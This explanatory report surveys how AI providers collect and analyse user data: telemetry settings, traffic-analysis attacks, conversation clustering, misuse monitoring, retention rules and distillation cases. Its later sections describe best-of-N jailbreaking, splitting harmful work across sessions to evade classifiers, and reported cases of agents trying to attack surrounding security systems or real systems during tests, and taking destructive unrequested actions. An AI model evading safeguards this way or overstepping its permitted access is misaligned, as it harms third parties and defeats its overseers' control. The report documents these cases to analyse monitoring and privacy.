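| Claude Code: transcripts sent with `/feedback` | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND=1` |
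| Claude Code: session ratings and their follow-up | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY=1` |
| Claude Code: all four of the above | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1` |
| Claude Code: names of websites it is about to fetch | `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` |
| Codex: usage metrics | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
| Codex: feedback | `enabled = false` under `[feedback]` |
| Copilot, individual plans: prompts, suggestions and code snippets for training | Opt-out under "Privacy" |
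| Cursor: code for training or storage by model companies | Privacy Mode |

The Copilot opt-out, which dates from GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026, effective 24 April), covers content. It may not stop the collection of engagement data.

Claude Code uses the same channel to send telemetry and to check which new functions to enable, so a developer who disables usage metrics also loses some of those functions, such as skills that sync with the account. Metrics, error reports and feedback uploads are generally off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

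*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (September 2025) scored the privacy policies of several assistants. Claude and Gemini scored well because they offered separate controls, detailed information about telemetry and clear retention periods. The others mostly offered one account-wide opt-out from training and kept data "for as long as is necessary". Codex, at least, now has separate switches for metrics and feedback.

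### Whisper Leak: topics from encrypted traffic

Account records and metrics describe a customer's activity, and the size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal what a conversation is about. Chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its approximate size or the pause before the next one. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could record both.

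In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such an observer could pick out one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated Quora questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on 20 versions of the money-laundering question not used in training.

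A score of 100% in the study means that a classifier separated the two groups perfectly. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text puts all 17 above 98%, but its results show only about a dozen that high.) The lowest scores were 71% and 78% for Amazon's two Nova models and 77% for Microsoft's small Phi model. Scores for Google's Gemini models were between 82% and 84%. Google sends many tokens at once, which hides the length of each. But two of Alibaba's models sent about four tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99% on them.

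These tests contained almost as many money-laundering questions as unrelated ones, a mix no real observer would encounter. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results for traffic in which only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. They estimated that an observer could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for the same 17 models, and half for eight models.

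That estimate is uncertain because, with at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, the tests could not rule out a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would raise five false alarms for each correct one. Microsoft's announcement, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), says that the precision figures are projections limited by the volume and variety of the data. But the classifiers improved with more data, and the study used only single questions. Long conversations, or many from one person, would probably give an observer more information.

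The researchers began warning providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models on its Azure cloud. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds filler text of random length to each piece of an answer. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied.

Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure, although filler text reduced its score against GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Projections from the original tests partly support this view. The attack scored 93.4% against the same model without filler, and an observer trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations was projected to be wrong about 98% of the time. However, an observer trying to catch only one in twenty was projected to make no mistakes.

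Other researchers have recovered more than topics. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from the lengths of their tokens. It also reports that *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy. The benchmark used 60,000 exchanges with models and 2,838 runs by groups of AI agents. An observer still needs access to the network traffic and a classifier trained for each provider, and the answer is only probable.

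The provider has the text while it is answering a request, so these methods matter for what it can still work out once the text is gone. A provider that kept the size and timing of every piece of an answer could guess at the topics of conversations it had deleted. Billing records usually hold only the total number of tokens, but McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who found that totals alone can reveal the target language of a translation, or which category a model chose when sorting text. If the insurer's claims tool approves claims in one word and explains every refusal in a paragraph, the token counts on the insurer's bill would show roughly how many claims it refuses.

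## How providers analyse conversations in bulk

A provider can learn far more from stored conversations than from token counts, but there are too many for its staff to read, so providers now use their own models to read and group them. Anthropic described the best-documented system, Clio, in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. OpenAI and Google run similar analyses.

### How Clio sorts conversations

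Suppose the insurer's developer fixes the renewal-date test in an ordinary Claude chat on a personal account, and Anthropic includes that chat in a random sample. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic analyses such samples.

Clio first extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. A program counts some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small model reads the whole conversation and answers a question, such as what the user wants overall, in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For example, it might answer "to fix a failing test that checks renewal dates".

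Clio then turns that sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The standard k-means method divides the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it would help people who run many accounts stay below the volume at which Clio would detect them.

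Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description. The developer's chat might be in a cluster titled "Debug and fix failing software tests". Clio then groups the clusters in further rounds, arranging thousands of them under a few dozen broad headings.

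Last comes an automated privacy check. A model grades each description from 1, which means that it could identify one person or a handful, to 5, which means that it identifies nobody. A grade of 3 means that the text narrows the author down to a few thousand people. Clio removes descriptions that contain private information, and analysts see only what is left. (When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the size minimums and this check, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts.)

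Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a provider can afford to repeat the analysis often.

### Anthropic's tests of accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude gives evasive answers about such material. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary tended to keep the most harmful request and drop others.

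Those figures apply only to what a conversation is about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests did not cover facets that judge Claude's behaviour or the user's mood. If a facet asks for a fault in every conversation, the model will report one. The prompt for naming clusters also favours titles that describe harm, so a correct answer given without hedging can be placed in a cluster about "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude chats cover several topics. Clio is therefore better at discovering what people do than at measuring how often they do it. To measure frequency, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

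To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade the data from 5,000 conversations at each stage, on the same five-point scale. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no cluster description scored 3 or below. The grading model had correctly graded 98% of 1,237 test examples that Anthropic prepared. This is good evidence that Clio seldom reveals private information by accident, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to make it do so.

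### What the studies have found

OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, September 2025), when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Software sorted the messages into categories the researchers had defined beforehand, including whether the user was asking for information, getting a task done or expressing themselves.

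According to the passages National Review quoted, writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to change the user's own text. About 10% of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% concerned programming.

Anthropic's figures look quite different. In February 2026, computing and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. One study counts messages and the other counts conversations, and Anthropic's category is wider than programming. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the two companies have different kinds of users, so neither study represents AI use in general.

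Anthropic's number comes from its Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The 2024 Clio results left out business customers, but the Index has covered Anthropic's own API since the September 2025 edition. Anthropic says this traffic comes mostly from businesses.

The fullest account of those customers is in the March 2026 edition, for which Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of traffic in February. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, up from 28% in August 2025, while chat use spread across more tasks. Two kinds of automated work, sales outreach (such as researching potential clients and drafting cold emails) and trading (such as watching markets and proposing investments), at least doubled their share in three months. API customers also used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class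 of model, more often for better-paid work. Its share rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage that a task normally earns, about twice the rise among chat users.

These shares of requests can mislead because the Index counts each of Claude Code's many calls as a separate task. But Anthropic still learns from the trends which kinds of work businesses are automating and where they will pay for a better model. A company without the traffic can't easily get that market knowledge.

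For the June 2026 edition, the latest on its index page in mid-November, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling, which shows hourly patterns. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m. local time, at 2.3 times their average rate, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

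Anthropic also linked survey answers to usage data, comparing what about 9,700 respondents thought of AI with how they used it in up to 20 sessions each. Those who most often handed whole tasks to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Women, who made up 12% of the linked sample, did a smaller share of their sessions in Claude Code than men in similar occupations. Anthropic published only group results, but its system had to connect each person's answers to that person's sessions to produce them.

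A study released on 5 November 2026 focused on one profession. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions of research use. The most common use was analysing data, which made up about a third of the sessions in Claude (33.7%) and nearly half of those in Claude Code (48.1%).

### How a small group can still show through

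Clio's size minimum resembles an older idea called k-anonymity, in which each person in a published dataset must look the same as at least k − 1 others. The minimum stops a provider from publishing a cluster about one person, but it doesn't limit what a reader can work out by combining the published numbers.

Suppose a provider publishes a cluster called "Manage HIV treatment at work", broken down by language, and withholds any number below 50.

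| Language | Actual users | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| English | 152 | 152 |
| Spanish | 61 | 61 |
| Icelandic | 1 | Withheld |
| All languages | 214 | 214 |

Subtracting 152 and 61 from 214 shows that exactly one Icelandic speaker asked about this. Most readers couldn't use that fact, but a manager who knows that their only Icelandic employee uses the chatbot now has reason to suspect that this employee asked, which the provider meant to hide.

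Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover withheld counts this way. It treats a recovered count as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the harm depend on what outsiders already know, which the provider can't control.

Deliberate attacks are a more serious worry. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and ran it on artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In up to 65% of cases, the attacker could recover the target's medical history from the published descriptions, and the attacker's answers were almost always right. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

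The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system, and the share of vulnerable chats fell as the dataset grew. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the sampling period, which Anthropic publishes only afterwards, and those conversations would have to be picked in the random sample and pass human review.

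Anthropic also commissioned a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from data that Anthropic was about to publish. The laboratory had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially as a result.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test left out their kind of attacker, and that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design before it runs. For now the practical risk from a single published dataset looks low. But the protection depends on attacks being difficult, and they will become easier if Anthropic opens the system to many more researchers, as it hopes to.

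### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker knows. It requires that the published result be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. An analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

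Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε makes the privacy guarantee stronger, and δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A provider meets this standard by adding random noise. Suppose that in the HIV example it uses ε = 0.5 for the total and ε = 0.5 for the breakdown by language. Each published number would then typically be off by about three. The provider might publish 212 users in all, 155 in English and 58 in Spanish, and subtracting the two languages from the total would give −1. A reader couldn't tell whether there were zero, one or five Icelandic speakers, while the English figure would be off by only about 2%. Each person counts once in the total and once under a language, so the two privacy losses add up to ε = 1. The provider must also fix the list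 of languages in advance, because otherwise the appearance of "Icelandic" in the list would reveal that person.

Numbers are easy to blur in this way, but written descriptions are harder, so Tamkin and colleagues did not attempt a formal guarantee. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, which avoids the problem by reducing conversations to keywords.

1. It turns each conversation into an embedding, as Clio does.
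2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres.
3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. Another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

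The total ε is the sum of the ε used for centres, sizes and keywords. The last model works only from keywords already protected by differential privacy, so it can't leak a name that isn't among them, even if it follows its instructions badly. Clio's protection, by contrast, depends on its models following their instructions.

Urania's method loses detail. Since one conversation can contribute five keywords, the noise in step 4 has to be five times as large as for a simple count. If Urania used ε = 1 for that step, each keyword's count would typically be off by about seven, and among 200 keywords, chance alone would raise one or two counts by more than 20. In a sample of 100 conversations, a keyword that fits 60 of them would still stand out, but one that fits six would be indistinguishable from noise. Urania also can't describe a new kind of use if no keyword on its fixed list matches it.

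*SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer differentially private method, points out that earlier work mostly releases each attribute separately. An analyst could learn how many conversations were in Spanish and how many were about health, but not how many were Spanish conversations about health.

Liu and colleagues measured the loss by running Urania and a simplified Clio on the same conversations and treating the simplified Clio's output as a stand-in for the truth. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes Google's use of Urania on real conversations with its Gemini image tool, where evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones. This suggests that descriptions of large clusters stay readable, or even improve when they are more general, but it provides little evidence about rare topics, where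 the noise does the most damage.

The guarantee protects a single conversation, not everything a person has written, because Liu and colleagues treat each conversation as one record. For someone with ten conversations about the same illness, the bound rises to 10ε, so at ε = 1 the factor of 2.7 becomes about 22,000. The guarantee also covers only the published descriptions. Google still holds the conversations and processes them with its software.

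### Who can run the studies, and who can check them

With these studies, providers can answer questions that outsiders can't. Public collections of chats, such as WildChat, which researchers gathered by offering free access to a chatbot, lean towards casual use. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found that a large share of the requests were for image-generator prompts, which were not among the main uses of Claude. A government deciding where to spend money on retraining would do better to use the Economic Index than WildChat or no data at all. Publishing the results also has a drawback for the provider, since competitors can read them.

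The company that collects the data usually chooses the questions, and nobody outside can repeat the analysis. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic tried to loosen this control by letting groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. The contracts let Anthropic review the studies only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations in its study involved people delegating consequential work, contrary to earlier research.

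Anthropic still controlled most of the process. It picked groups it already knew, ran the analysis on its own servers, and checked every cluster before release. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, and withheld one of Oxford's facets because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading results. It has published the data that the researchers received, so others can check their conclusions but not the earlier sorting. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there went wrong on Claude's traffic, and no researcher could open a Claude conversation to find out why. Barring researchers from reading conversations protects users but also prevents the most obvious check. Giving an independent auditor access to a small sample of raw chats would be one way to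 check the results while still protecting users.

Users have little say in whether their conversations are sampled. Anthropic describes Clio in its online privacy centre, and its privacy policy allows it to analyse anonymised, aggregated conversations, but users have to look for this information. Anthropic directly tells people who take part in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of their usage. For the 2026 pilot, it took Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but it describes no such condition for ordinary chats.

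Policyholders who write to the insurer's claims assistant may not even know that a Claude model answers them. Unless the insurer tells them, they have no reason to suspect that their claims might count towards a statistic about how businesses use AI.

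## How stored records are used to detect misuse

Providers also search stored conversations for customers who use their models for fraud, hacking or weapons work. Most safety checks happen while the model is answering. A classifier reads the prompt and the reply, then lets the exchange through, blocks it, or flags it for someone to review later. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the checks it could already run under zero data retention (ZDR) judged each interaction separately.

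Cross-request monitoring means examining many requests together for signs of misuse. It requires a record of what an account sent yesterday or last week, so it conflicts with a promise to store nothing.

### Misuse that a single request doesn't show

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets past the model's safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that judges each attempt separately would block about 297 and let about three through. A program that could compare the attempts could detect that they were near-copies of one request and stop the account long before the 300th.

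Attackers can also split a plan into parts that look harmless. In a briefing reported by Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The company's own IT staff might ask the same questions for good reasons, so detecting misuse depends on looking at the questions together and considering who is asking.

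A careful attacker divides the work among many accounts. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker, often from metadata such as network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests.

Misuse is also harder to trace among business customers, because thousands of people may reach the model through one company's account. OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to their requests. Without one, every policyholder who uses the insurer's claims assistant looks like the same customer to OpenAI, and one scammer among them could disrupt the service for everybody.

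### How much a flag proves

An invented example shows how much history helps. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, each of which sends 200 requests a month, and one account in 10,000 is malicious. Its classifier flags 5% of requests from malicious accounts and 1% of requests from benign ones. The chance that a flagged request came from a malicious account is

(0.0001 × 0.05) / (0.0001 × 0.05 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

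Over a month, the classifier would raise about two million flags, of which only 1,000 would concern malicious accounts, so a single flag is right about 0.05% of the time. Malicious accounts are so rare that the classifier's occasional mistakes about other accounts far outnumber its correct flags.

Now suppose the provider counts flags per account. A malicious account collects ten a month on average, and a benign one collects two. If flags arise independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that an account collects exactly k of them as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average. Adding up the chances for ten or more gives about 54% for a malicious account and 0.0047% for a benign one. The chance that an account with ten or more flags is malicious is then

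(0.0001 × 0.54) / (0.0001 × 0.54 + 0.9999 × 0.000047) ≈ 0.54

The rule catches 54% of malicious accounts and is right 54% of the time. The two figures match by coincidence.

| What the provider investigates | Malicious | Benign | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 1,000 requests | About 2 million requests | 0.05% |
| Accounts with eight or more flags | 78 accounts | About 1,100 accounts | 7% |
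| Accounts with ten or more flags | 54 accounts | About 46 accounts | 54% |
| Ten or more flags, if one benign account in 1,000 does security testing | 54 accounts | About 590 accounts | 8% |

Keeping a month of history lets a provider review only accounts with at least ten flags, which cuts the work from two million flags to about 100 accounts. Nearly half of those accounts are innocent, and the rule misses 46 of the 100 accounts that are actually malicious. Lowering the threshold to eight flags catches more malicious accounts but also selects about a thousand more innocent ones. Accounts that barely reach the ten-flag threshold are less likely to be malicious than the average selected account. Only about 25% of accounts with exactly ten flags are malicious, compared with about 89% of those with twelve.

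The calculation overstates the classifier's accuracy, because real flags aren't independent. The insurer's security team might trigger the classifier all month just by doing its job. If one benign account in 1,000 does such work and draws flags as often as an attacker, the rule is right only about 8% of the time. An attacker can also evade the rule by spreading the 200 requests over 20 accounts, each of which would get half a flag on average.

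A high number of flags is a good reason to investigate an account, but not to ban it automatically. Investigating usually requires the text of the requests. Anthropic keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so it could count their flags without storing their prompts. But an investigator with only ten "possible hacking" labels couldn't tell a security tester from a thief, and Anthropic couldn't run an improved classifier on last month's requests.

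### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that it would require all prompts and responses to be retained for 30 days for its most capable models. The rule applied even to customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements and to those who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By November, Anthropic's list of Covered Models also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

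Anthropic said its main reason for storing the records was to detect attacks that only become visible across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state espionage and data extortion. It added in its launch announcement that the records would help it find and reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave another reason, which the security blog rud.is considers better grounded. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attackers had used compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This reason concerns the customer's own interests. If a thief used the insurer's key, the requests would appear to come from the insurer, which would have given up one way of noticing the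 theft by choosing ZDR.

Anthropic promised to use the records kept under the rule only for safety and never to train models on them. Besides the limits on staff access described earlier, eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of who opened their data. Records of requests made through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud stay in that company's cloud.

In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic said it expected businesses used to zero retention to dislike the decision. It also saw a real risk to its own business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Five days later, OpenAI promised approved customers zero retention on its most capable models.

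The most straightforward objection is that the requirement overrode agreements customers had already negotiated. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, pointed this out and noted that there was no opt-out. A customer could still avoid the requirement by using an older Claude model instead of the best one. But Forrester also warned that any software supplier could switch to Fable 5 overnight. Since the rule applies wherever the model is used, the insurer's data could be stored because of its supplier's choice.

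Forrester also worried about the US government. It noted that the 30-day period matched the one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and concluded that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. The match is weak evidence, because the order, as Forrester describes it, covers access to models, while Anthropic's rule covers customers' prompts. But Anthropic did move closer to the government soon afterwards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after a US export-control order had forced it to suspend both models, Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts of significant misuse patterns. It didn't promise to hand over customers' conversations.

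Anthropic's discretion over which prompts to keep is harder to defend. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that neither company has disclosed what it counts as "unsafe". A customer therefore can't predict which of its prompts Anthropic will delete after 30 days and which it will flag and keep for far longer. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions and refused to run its verified tests if Anthropic would store the questions.

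Anthropic has since begun to replace the rule with a system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

### What the records have shown

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work without human help. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. This would make many individual requests look legitimate, since such firms also scan networks and try out passwords.

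By September 2026, attackers with far fewer resources were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks with API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's software switched between the keys so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used another stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

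These cases support the argument about compromised keys. To detect a stolen key, a provider has to notice that the account is being used differently, which requires some record of how the owner normally uses it. Much of that record could be metadata, such as request times, volumes and locations, so the cases are stronger evidence for keeping a usage history than for storing every prompt.

In other cases, detection depended on the content of the records. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to look up suppliers, draft tender documents and request price quotes.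 Anthropic says these requests seem "individually mundane", which makes this kind of buying hard to catch. But the buyer had also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. The goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers.

Investigators sometimes need to link accounts as well as requests. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was building a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

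These cases offer less support for the 30-day rule. Apart from one distillation case, everything in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, on which customers can still have zero data retention. Anthropic has therefore published almost no cases of misuse of the models that the rule covers. Those models' stronger safeguards and the rule may deter attackers, or attackers may get what they need from weaker models.

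The best evidence that zero data retention (ZDR) helps people hide comes from a biology case. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't offered. The platform used a ZDR service to hide the scientists' content, but its developers did their own programming through accounts outside that service, which probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about their software. The operator was back within days of a ban, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with ZDR.

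For the investigation, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists had broken Anthropic's rules by using Claude from unsupported countries, but a search that finds a few worrying projects this way also exposes the unpublished work of many researchers who pose no danger.

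### Accusations of copying

Providers also use their records to protect their business, for example against unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to distill Claude.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

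Anthropic's post includes an example of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A business might send the same prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic traced the accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic says the metadata led it to particular researchers. The metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new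 model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't list the metadata fields it used, but the episode shows that metadata can identify people as well as accounts, even when those people try to hide. Most ZDR agreements don't cover metadata.

In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
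|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; Anthropic says it ran a reseller through a shell company |
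| SenseTime | None | No total; Anthropic says it bought users' transcripts from data vendors |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies by daily volume. They measure how much traffic Anthropic attributed to each company, not how much the copying improved anyone's model. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train its Qwen models, but it hasn't published evidence that would let a reader confirm this.

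The records contained a lot of information about people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person. An engineer's requests exposed working passwords and keys from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek's traffic included credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic examined this incidental data while investigating the copying and published descriptions of it.

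Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it names and uses the findings to argue for US controls on chip exports to China. Other firms have reported similar behaviour, which makes the accusations more credible, although one of those firms, OpenAI, also competes with the accused companies.

### When the model is the problem

Sometimes the danger comes from the model even though the customer has done nothing wrong. Companies now let models run commands, move files and work for hours unattended, so a model that misreads an instruction can delete data or send it to the wrong place. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists destructive actions that agents take without instructions as one of the reasons for monitoring.

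OpenAI runs classifiers over the reasoning and actions of its Astra models, released in autumn 2026, while customers use them. The classifiers automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

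When OpenAI's monitor interrupts a task, what happens next depends on how the customer is using the model. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, someone using ChatGPT or Codex can often read what the monitor found and let the task continue. In the API, the task ends with an error code and can't resume. The monitor covers the Responses endpoint only when the developer uses certain features, such as saved reasoning, and doesn't cover Chat Completions at all. A developer who chooses an endpoint for technical reasons may therefore also determine whether the monitor runs.

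OpenAI can't give customers with zero data retention (ZDR) a detailed explanation when its system interrupts their work. If an insurer's claims assistant began deleting policy files, OpenAI might stop it but couldn't tell the insurer exactly what it had detected. The insurer would have to reconstruct the events from its own logs, and might find that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

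Stored transcripts help detect misuse only if someone examines them. A letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, criticises Anthropic over incidents in which its models attacked real systems during the company's own tests, which involved no customer traffic. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had the transcripts but didn't begin reviewing them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

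### Deciding whether to tell the police

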